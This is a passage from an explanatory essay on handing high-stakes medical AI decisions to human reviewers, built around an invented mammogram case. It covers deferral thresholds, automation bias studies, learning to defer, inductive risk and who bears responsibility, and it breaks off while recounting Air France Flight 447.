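# Human-in-the-loop deferral, trust and responsibility in high-stakes AI decisions

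## What deferral to a human is, and what is in dispute

In deferral, an AI system hands a case, or part of one, to a person instead of deciding or advising on it. Developers use it where a wrong answer can do serious harm, so that the software handles the cases on which it is reliable and a person takes the rest. Most of the research concerns medicine, though computer scientists have also studied deferral in content moderation and wildlife conservation. The person who takes the case is a human in the loop, someone who must act or approve before an AI-assisted decision takes effect. Supporters argue that deferral earns trust and keeps someone accountable, while critics argue that it spreads responsibility over more people and hides value choices made in setting up the system.

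An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Joan Pell, 58, has a routine mammogram. Software scores each image from 0 to 100 for signs of cancer, and the hospital has set it to report "no sign of cancer" below 20 and "suspicious" above 70. Pell's image scores 41, so the software reports neither result and displays a message referring the image to a radiologist, who has sixty others to read that afternoon. The radiologist sees a faint density, judges it harmless and clears her. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a cancer in the same place.

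The 20 and the 70 are deferral thresholds, the cut-offs that determine which cases the AI handles and which go to a person. The radiologist's mistake is a false negative, a missed case. If the radiologist had called Pell back for a biopsy and the tissue had been healthy, that would have been a false positive, a false alarm.

### Four ways to divide the work

Pell's hospital could have used the same software and radiologist in a different arrangement. In the simplest one, the AI advises on every case. The screen would have shown "probably clear" for Pell, because 41 is below the cutoff of 50, as it would have for a score of 3. The radiologist would still decide, but the screen wouldn't show which advice was uncertain.

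Another design keeps the advice but shows how uncertain it is. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional assistant that reads a 78-year-old's chest X-ray. It puts the probability of fluid in the lungs at 72 percent, plus or minus 11, and adds that its training data came mostly from younger patients. In a related design from the same group, described in MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, the software can also request a particular test or recommend a specialist. This is not strictly deferral, since the doctor still sees the advice, but it similarly aims to show doctors when to rely on their own judgement.

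Pell's case involves selective prediction, in which the AI shows its answer only when that answer passes a reliability test and otherwise abstains. It can abstain on only part of a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave hospital clinicians an AI that assessed three possible causes of a patient's breathing failure. It could show a score for pneumonia but only the message "the model defers to you" for heart failure. Designers usually test such systems in simulations, which assume that people who receive this message decide just as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues found that this assumption does not fully hold, because clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained left sick patients untreated more often than clinicians working without it.

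Finally, the AI may decide some cases alone and refer the rest, which is partial automation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses conformal prediction. The software produces a list of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a probability the designer sets in advance, say 95%. If the list has one entry, the software acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses. But the 95% is an average over all cases, and the errors can be concentrated in the cases the software decides alone. When there are only two possible answers, for example, a list with both cannot be wrong. If the software decides 60 of every 100 images alone and all 5 permitted errors fall among those 60, its error rate on the images no doctor sees is about 8%.

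A good average can also mislead about safety. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a tool that marks a "Gray Zone" of cancer-screening judgments for human review. Researchers examined two algorithms that the US regulator had cleared and found that the one with better performance metrics was less safe under the strictest safety requirements.

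The choice between selective prediction and partial automation matters most for a woman whose image scores 12. A radiologist reads her image with "no sign of cancer" beside it under selective prediction, but nobody reads it under partial automation.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's or patient's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The most common definition comes from the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that they treat trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals. Reliance is how often people follow AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. A radiologist with sixty images to read may be in that position. Pell, by contrast,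 may trust or distrust the software, but she never sees its output, so she has no advice to follow or reject.

Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the system is accurate and low where it is not. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition from older research on automation, in which trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A radiologist who trusts accurate software because the vendor's representative was persuasive has the right amount of trust for now, but will probably keep trusting the software if it gets worse. Calibration is harder to measure than trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many studies still ask for one overall rating of trust, which cannot show whether trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy.

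More trust is therefore not always better. In an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The experimenters told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants scored 81% on the first ten, where following the AI more would have helped them, and 58% on the last ten, where they would have done better to ignore it. Their average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03.

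Half of the participants recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Those judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, so the loss came from people giving up right answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. A collapse from 90% to zero within 40 recordings is much steeper than most hospitals are likely to see, and the participants had no patient in front of them. But the result is more worrying because a steep collapse ought to be easier to notice than a slow one.

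Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real products may err less often than 12 times in 40, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond to a wrong suggestion than of how many errors a clinic would see.

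Automation bias is the main practical argument for selective prediction, since people cannot follow a wrong answer they are never shown. The kind of wrong answer also matters, because a mistaken "clear" pushes the reader towards a false negative and a mistaken "suspicious" towards a false positive. A design that prevents one kind of error may leave the other as common as before.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

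The review *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* observes that writers on medical AI often use these three words interchangeably. In Pell's case, they refer to different people.

A person is responsible for a decision when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and acted freely. The radiologist had some control, because they could have called Pell back. It is less clear that they could have known what might follow, because the screen did not show whether the image had scored 21 or 69. It is also doubtful that they acted freely, given the workload of sixty images. Some of the blame seems to belong to the radiologist and some to whoever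 set the cut-offs and the workload. If everyone involved has a good enough excuse, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems fairly to blame.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A hospital review board is such a forum for the radiologist. If the board heard the radiologist's explanation, found that most competent readers would have cleared the same image, and closed the case, the radiologist would have been accountable without being to blame. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A hospital that published its cut-offs on its website would be transparent about them, but nobody would yet have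 to defend them.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can fall on a party whom nobody blames. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* sets out three models. In a reliance model, a clinician who reasonably follows a certified system gets some legal protection. In a deviance model, the AI is only a tool and the clinician stays fully liable. In a no-fault model, insurance or a collective fund compensates the patient. The reliance model does not fit deferral well, because a radiologist who received no advice cannot claim to have relied on it. The protection would presumably lapse in just the cases that were hardest for the software. Doctors who disagree with AI advice could also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

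So the radiologist might have to explain, the hospital's insurer might have to pay, and a committee that does neither might be partly to blame. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the phrase "accountability vacuum" for hospitals where nobody has clearly allocated such duties, even though relevant law exists. Professional bodies are trying to address this problem. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 on how different parties should bear responsibility.

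### The two claims

Supporters claim that deferral improves trust and accountability. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues expect it to produce calibrated trust, because people have better reason to believe an AI's answers if it abstains when unsure. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that patients may also gain confidence, since a clinician can modify or reject what the AI recommends. Deferral also means that a named person has made the decision and can explain it. Some supporters think this last point would hold even if AI became the better diagnostician. In an article summarised by UVA Research News in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that however accurate AI becomes, it cannot take over the duties of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking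 responsibility for the outcome.

Critics claim that deferral spreads responsibility and conceals value choices. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that harm can start in a model's development, integration, local set-up or clinical use, with no single party solely responsible. Critics fear diffusion of responsibility, in which each person's sense of duty, or share of blame, weakens as more parties take part. They also fear that too much blame will fall on the doctor, who becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* partly supports this second fear. Thirteen of the papers it covers keep responsibility with the clinician, while two observe that influence over decisions is moving to vendors, developers and workflow designers.

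Where to set the lower cut-off is a value choice. Moving it from 20 to 30 would save reading time, but some cancers would be missed. Pell and her radiologist cannot tell from the screen whether somebody decided that this trade was not worth making or never considered it. Sterz and colleagues record a broader worry that human oversight may legitimise imperfect systems.

Both claims could be true. Pell could trust the service more because a doctor reads the difficult images, without ever learning how the hospital decided which images are difficult. The radiologist could owe the review board a full explanation even though others deserved much of the blame. Both claims could also be false, if patients lost trust in software that passed their scans to a doctor, and the hospital published its cut-offs and named the person who chose them.

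The claims do conflict over the thresholds. In Bovens's sense of accountability, people account for their own conduct. Deferral gives the board someone to question about the reading of Pell's image, but no one to question about the thresholds of 20 and 70 unless the hospital has assigned someone to answer for them. Some of the disagreement may also come from comparing deferral with different alternatives. It adds a person who can answer if the alternative is software that decides everything alone, but it adds a vendor and a committee if the alternative is a radiologist who reads every image unaided.

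Each part of the dispute needs different evidence. Questionnaires and interviews can show whether patients and clinicians trust a system that defers. Testing whether that trust is calibrated takes experiments in which researchers know the right answers and can see what people do with wrong advice. Experiments can also measure how responsible people feel and whom they blame in an invented case, but whether the blame is fitting is a question for argument. Observation in clinics can reveal whether the person who receives the deferred cases has the time and information to decide them. Laws and contracts set out who must answer or pay for harm, and case records show who did, at least when someone noticed the harm and pursued it. Documents are the main evidence of whether a value choice stayed hidden, because they can show who picked the cut-offs, on what grounds, and whether anyone told the radiologists.

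## Theory: how a deferral threshold encodes value choices

Anyone who sets two cut-offs, like the 20 and 70 at Joan Pell's hospital, takes a position on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, and on how much of a doctor's time is worth using to avoid either. A rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970 lets us work out that position from the cut-offs.

### Chow's rule with unequal costs

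Suppose software estimates a probability p that a patient has cancer. It can clear her, flag her as suspicious or refer her to a doctor. Clearing her has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss. Flagging her has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. Referring her takes the doctor's time, which is the only loss if the doctor is always right. So the software should refer her whenever clearing and flagging both have a higher expected loss than referral.

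Chow gave both kinds of error the same cost. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the cut-offs for when the costs differ. The software clears everyone whose p is below the ratio of the cost of referral to the cost of a miss. It flags everyone whose p is above 1 minus the ratio of the cost of referral to the cost of a false alarm.

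Let a false alarm cost 1 and a referral 0.3. The units don't matter, because only the ratios affect the result. If a miss costs 10, the software clears patients below 0.03, flags those above 0.70 and refers everyone in between. If a miss costs 50, the upper cut-off stays at 0.70 but the lower one falls to 0.006. For a patient at p = 0.02, the expected costs are:

| | Clear her | Flag her | Refer her |
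|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 10 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| A miss costs 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

The software clears the patient under one valuation and refers her under the other, although the image and the probability are the same. Among 10,000 patients like her, 200 have cancer, so referring them all takes 50 readings for each cancer found. If each reading counts as a loss of 0.3, referral is worthwhile when a missed cancer counts as a loss of more than 15. The hospital has to decide whether 50 readings are too many to find one cancer, and it cannot settle that with better data on the software's accuracy.

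Whether to refer a patient also depends on the cost of a doctor's time. According to Hu, referral is never worthwhile when its cost exceeds the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, that limit is about 0.91. A hospital so short of radiologists that it set the cost of a referral at 0.95 would refer nobody. Its software would clear every patient with an estimated risk below 0.09 and flag the rest.

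### What "90% confident" implies

Many systems use a simpler rule, Chow's original version, in which the software answers only if it is, say, 90% confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes this rule using a single cost c, which determines both cut-offs. The software abstains when p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it clears patients with p below 0.10 and flags those with p above 0.90.

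Any pair of cut-offs implies a ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm, equal to (1 − upper cut-off) / lower cut-off. For 0.03 and 0.70 the ratio is 10. For 0.10 and 0.90 it is 1, so the "90% confident" rule makes sense only if missing a cancer is no worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Under that rule the software clears a patient at p = 0.09, because her estimated probability of being healthy is 91%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as 1, clearing her has an expected loss of 0.9, three times the loss from referring her.

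Nobody can infer value choices from the cut-offs at Pell's hospital without knowing what share of women at each score turn out to have cancer. If the scores were percentage chances of cancer, cut-offs of 20 and 70 would imply that a missed cancer is only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the lower cut-off to 30 would reduce the ratio to 1. A committee would be unlikely to vote for either ratio. But a score of 20 need not mean a 20% chance of cancer. If only 2 in 1,000 women with that score had cancer, and 70 did mean 70%, the implied ratio would be 150.

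Developers often don't know the costs, and some look for methods that don't require them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limits on how often the software may abstain in each class. Hu thinks stated costs introduce subjectivity and prefers to make the software's output as informative as possible about the true class. According to *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), developers more commonly set the threshold so that the software handles a target share of cases alone.

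None of these methods removes the value choice. With a workload target and an ordinary confidence score, the two types of error still count equally, and the target determines how many referrals are as bad as one error. If the hospital has enough radiologists to set the cut-off at 90% confidence, it treats an error as ten times as bad as a referral. If staff leave and the cut-off drops to 80%, it treats an error as only five times as bad, even if nobody there thinks errors have become less serious.

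### Learning to defer

Doctors make mistakes, and a rule for referring cases to them should take those mistakes into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method for this called learning to defer. Their example is software that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would refer such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the software's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues prove that their method reduces to the older approach when the human's expected error is the same on every case.

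The doctor's errors can change the cut-offs a lot. Suppose the doctor misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and the costs stay the same, including 10 for a miss. The software should then refer patients whose estimated probability of cancer is between about 0.05 and 0.21, instead of between 0.03 and 0.70, so a less reliable doctor gets fewer cases at both ends of the range. The software now flags a patient at 0.30 without referring her, because the doctor would too often miss a cancer.

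Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to jointly train a model that predicts the diagnosis and a rule that decides whether the model or the expert should make it. Joint training can fit a simple model mainly to the patients whom the expert misdiagnoses. The method needs the expert's past decisions on cases with known answers. In its standard form, the system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

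Choosing by who is "likely to be right" again assumes that all errors are equally bad. The software gives the patient at p = 0.02 a 98% chance of being healthy, while the doctor just described would be right about 90% of patients like her. The software therefore clears her, however bad a miss would be. If a miss carries a loss of 50, clearing her is the worse decision, with an expected loss of 1.00 compared with about 0.60 for referring her. Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows unequal losses, but their main analysis counts every mistake the same. They also include a setting that makes deferral more or less frequent, and suggest tuning it like any other technical parameter.

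The method also usually assumes that the expert's reliability is fixed. But *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks such changes and gives the expert fewer cases as they tire. In a simulation with chest X-rays, it raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.837. They exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue in the simulation to make the methods easier to tell apart, and they have not tested the system with real clinicians.

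A system like this also changes the threshold during the day. If the doctor in the worked example has the false-alarm rates from the mammogram study, with a miss still weighted at 10, the lower cut-off rises from about 0.058 in the early morning to 0.070 in the late morning. A radiologist would then read the image of a patient at 0.065 if it arrived at eight, but the software would clear it unread if it arrived at eleven. Both decisions are right under the stated weights, but she might reasonably object. Mou and colleagues warn that the software's growing share of cases can reduce human oversight if the software is the one making mistakes, and that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

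Another assumption is that the doctor performs equally well whatever mix of cases the software sends. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. That may be desirable if the rare class is the dangerous one, but it gives the doctor an unusual mix of cases.

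To test whether this matters, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one. Radiologists, who are used to rare diseases, may not expect an even mix, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown. The result still counts against treating a doctor's accuracy as a constant that developers can measure beforehand.

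There is little evidence on how learning to defer performs with real human readings. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, say theirs is the first test on medical images with actual human annotations. On 324 chest X-rays, standard learning to defer was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone and almost the same as the radiologists alone (91.9%). A version that could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's advice reached 97.5%. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one artificial expert, which removes many of the individual strengths the method is meant to exploit. On two larger datasets, the standard method beat both the AI and the humans by one to five percentage points.

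### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had reached a similar conclusion about values without using algebra. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

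The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results.

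The form of communication matters for software too. Jeffrey's objection has some force for a system that displays "2%" and leaves the decision to the radiologist. It doesn't apply to a system that clears patients by itself, because clearing someone is accepting a hypothesis. It also has little force for selective prediction, because a radiologist who sees "no sign of cancer" can't recover the probability behind the message and apply a different standard to it.

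Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of the toxic chemical dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours, and somebody had to decide how to count the doubtful ones. The people who label training images for medical AI face the same problem. If they label doubtful images as healthy, the software will report lower probabilities of disease for patients with similar images. Their choice therefore affects a hospital's decisions even if the hospital sets its cut-offs carefully.

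### Whose values

Some medical ethicists argue that if a threshold requires a value judgement, the patient should make it. Rosalind McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. Ranking treatments by how far they prolong life assumes that living longer matters most, but a patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. McDougall argues for "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's priorities shape the recommendation. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022), Jonathan Birch and colleagues apply this reasoning to thresholds. They object to building thresholds into diagnostic software because patients differ in how they weigh a false positive against a false negative, and they want clinicians to find out what each patient thinks.

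Software could do this quite easily by keeping the probability and calculating the cut-offs from each patient's own ratio. A woman whose mother died of a cancer found too late might consider a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, while a woman who has had two painful biopsies for nothing might consider it 10 times as bad. At p = 0.02, the system would refer the first woman and clear the second, as each would want.

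The harder problem is that a patient's choice also affects other patients. A miss and a false alarm mostly harm her, but a referral takes a radiologist's time from somebody else. If every patient could choose 50, everyone would wait longer, including women whose images are far more suspicious. This suggests dividing the choice, so that patients have a say in how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, while the health service decides how much weight to give a doctor's time. Many people would also struggle to put a number on the comparison, and a screening service that processes thousands of images a week has no obvious moment to ask. A default ratio that patients could change seems more realistic than interviewing each of them.

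### How abstention can treat groups unequally

A single pair of cut-offs can affect groups of patients differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones and colleagues tested models on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays, and let them abstain when their confidence was low. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

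Abstaining when unsure can make software less accurate on the cases it still answers. Suppose, as an invented example, the software has learned a misleading shortcut and is right about only 40 of 100 patients in one group. Its confident answers come from the shortcut, so most of them are wrong, but 20 of the 30 answers it is least sure about are right. If it abstains on those 30, it is right about only 20 of the remaining 70, and its accuracy in this group drops from 40% to 29%. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. A hospital should therefore check accuracy by group before it adds an option to abstain, because abstention won't repair a large gap.

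The same reported probability can also correspond to different actual risks in different groups. Suppose the software reports a 0.02 probability of cancer for each of two women. This is correct for women like the first, but 5% of women like the second have cancer, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. With a lower cut-off of 0.03, the software clears both. The hospital intended to value every missed cancer at 10, but for the second woman the cut-off has the same effect as valuing a miss at 4. Such errors are plausible, since *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) reviews studies in which medical models' reported confidence exceeds their accuracy, by amounts that vary between specialties.

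Withholding doubtful predictions could in principle deprive one group of useful advice. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, looked for this effect in emergency-department records from two American hospital systems. They combined clinicians' recorded decisions with a simulation of how clinicians respond to AI predictions, and used a second model to hide predictions that were uncertain or probably wrong. For discharge decisions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the clinicians alone scored 0.905 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Their score was 0.814 when they saw every prediction and 0.914 when the system hid the uncertain ones. For triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions lost some of the AI's benefit.

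Suppression did not cause the unfairness that Brown and colleagues had feared. Where the AI outperformed the clinicians, suppression improved on the clinicians' accuracy without widening the gaps in error rates between groups. Where the clinicians were better, they were at least as fair on their own. These results are mildly reassuring, but the fairness score adds together the gaps for race, age and gender, so a narrower gap in one could offset a wider gap in another. The simulation also leaves out Jabbour and colleagues' finding that abstention itself affects clinicians.

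Developers can also deliberately make deferral rates differ between groups. In one experiment by Madras and colleagues, a model predicted whether defendants would reoffend and could defer to a second model that simulated a heavily biased human decision-maker. The first model learned to defer at different rates for Black defendants and others, which offset some of the bias. Whether the model or the simulated human decided a case therefore depended partly on the defendant's race. Some people would call that a fair correction and others discrimination. The developers had to set a number for how much accuracy to give up for fairness, which is as much a value choice as how heavily to penalize a miss.

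### When a threshold is easier to audit than a doctor

Doctors make these value choices too. A radiologist deciding whether to call a woman back weighs a miss against a false alarm but does not write the weights down, and a colleague may use different ones. A threshold arguably improves on this because a committee can debate the number before anyone applies it. An auditor who sees thresholds of 0.03 and 0.70 in a hospital's settings can also work out that the hospital considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms. To learn the same about a radiologist, the auditor would need hundreds of past decisions and a good estimate of the risk in each case.

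The advantage depends on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Tang and Chen compare two models with the same error rate, only one of which is less confident when it is wrong. Only that model's confidence is useful to an auditor who wants to check it against outcomes. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is at least partly fixable, since Tang and Chen's own system reduced a standard measure of it by a factor of 9 to 126 on three of four kinds of medical task, though not on counting cells.

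Probabilities that are right at first can also go wrong later. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising a confidence cut-off reliably improves accuracy only if the answers above any cut-off are right at least as often as those just below it. This condition nearly held in tests on hospital triage data. It failed on film ratings when people's tastes changed over time and the confidence score depended on how much past data the system had. There, abstaining by that score was no more dependable than abstaining at random. A hospital that replaces its scanners could have the same problem. An auditor would then see a strict cut-off as cautious, even though it no longer made anyone safer.

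Even with perfect probabilities, an auditor can recover only part of the valuation. The simple formula assumes that a referral carries the same loss whether or not the patient is ill. If a delay harms sick patients more, that assumption is false, and Hu shows that many different sets of losses then lead to the same two cut-offs. For an auditor to recover the full valuation, the hospital would have to record its reasons as well as its cut-offs.

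Learning to defer makes the auditor's work even harder. Its deferral rule is usually a trained network that compares the software with the doctor on each case, so there may be no cut-off to read. An auditor can send it test cases and see which ones it refers, but that is close to how one would study a radiologist. Anyone outside the development team also needs access, which the people selected for checks by the Dutch benefits authorities' risk model did not have.

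The audit also covers only the cases the software decides. With cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.70, every patient whose probability falls between them goes to a doctor, who still weighs a miss against a false alarm in private. The weights make the most difference for these patients. To open its values to inspection in every case, a hospital would have to give its radiologists the probability and the agreed ratio along with the image, and record when they departed from the ratio.

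## Theory: whether adding a human locates responsibility or spreads it

Supporters of deferral say that it gives every hard decision an owner. Their argument relies on two of the usual conditions for responsibility, control over the outcome and knowledge of what might follow. It runs roughly like this:

1. Someone is responsible for a decision only if they meet the control and knowledge conditions.
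2. Software cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
3. A doctor who receives a deferred case controls the decision and knows enough to make it.
4. So deferring a case puts a responsible person where there would otherwise be none.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise and how much the conclusion covers. Even if the radiologist was fully responsible for misreading Joan Pell's mammogram, someone else set the cut-offs and the workload.

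### Control and knowledge in a deferred case

Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, apply both conditions to a doctor who receives AI advice. They think the usual worry about machines that act alone does not apply, since the doctor still makes the final diagnosis. But opaque advice weakens the doctor's knowledge, because the doctor can't argue with it as they could with a colleague's second opinion. The doctor also has no control over the software's training data.

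Abstention removes part of this problem. When the software abstains, the radiologist has no opaque advice to interpret, and in that respect meets the knowledge condition better than one who gets advice on every case. But the radiologist still needs to know how the software has changed which images reach them.

Suppose 0.5% of all women screened have cancer, but 5% of those whose images the software refers to a radiologist do. The radiologist sees a faint density that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If a woman with this density had been picked at random from everyone screened, her probability of cancer would be about 5%. If the software referred her, it is about 34%, or somewhat less if the software's score already reflected the density. A radiologist who doesn't know the cancer rate among referred women may clear a woman they would otherwise have called back.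 The hospital could tell them the rate, so whether the radiologist meets the knowledge condition depends largely on whether somebody else informs them.

Some writers also want the software to explain its reasoning. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that people can use AI accountably without such explanations. That seems right for deferral. The radiologist could manage without knowing why the software gave Pell's image a 41. The score, the cut-offs and the cancer rate among referred women would be more useful.

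Control is also a matter of degree. The radiologist had control over each decision that afternoon, but not over all of them together. They could have spent ten minutes on Pell's image, or on any other, but spending ten minutes on each of the other sixty would have taken ten hours.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's policies that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. He wanted to judge each official by what they personally contributed, with ignorance and compulsion as possible excuses. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, as well as holding the whole group responsible without distinguishing its members.

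In Pell's case, that means asking about each party separately:

| | What they controlled | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software scores images | Which cancers it tends to score too low |
| Hospital committee | The cut-offs and the radiologists' workload | How many cancers each choice would miss |
| Radiologist | The reading of Pell's image | How common cancer is among referred women |

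All three could meet both conditions for their own part. But the developer might know that the software underrates faint densities but never tell the committee, and the committee might know the cancer rate among referred women but never tell the radiologist. The group would have had enough knowledge and control to prevent the harm, but no single person in it would have.

### The responsibility gap

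Thompson's officials were all human, so an investigator with enough time could at least ask what each of them knew. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that machines that learn create a harder problem:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer has this control and passes it to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do.
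3. A machine that learns changes its own rules through experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

One of Matthias's examples is software that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy samples, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely, which meant accepting more false alarms. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check the diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He dismisses this because the developers built the software for places with no expert, and nobody would need it if an expert were available.

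Deferral partly answers that footnote. A hospital may have enough pathologists for only a fifth of its samples, and they can take responsibility for that fifth. If the software decides the other four-fifths alone, Matthias's argument still applies to those.

Matthias's third premise is weaker for software whose developers stop training it before release, because its rules no longer change and a hospital can measure how often it is wrong. Somebody can be responsible for that error rate even if nobody is to blame for a particular error. A committee that expects its lower cut-off to miss 12 cancers a year can't say which women will have them, but it has accepted those misses and can fairly be asked why. Matthias thinks statistics don't help, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift. Requiring such a guarantee sets the standard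 too high. He himself approves of the designers' decision to prefer false alarms to misses, and if they deserve credit for that choice, it seems they could also be blamed for a worse one.

### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that blame will fall on the nearest person, rather than on nobody, as Matthias fears. The title compares a technology's operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

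Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. About four hours into the flight, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot needs reliable airspeed data, so it disengaged. The flight computer switched to Alternate Law, a mode in which it no longer prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. Of the three pilots, the two junior ones were at the controls. One pulled back on his stick, the nose rose, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The aircraft was still high enough for this more than a minute later, but the pilot kept trying to climb.

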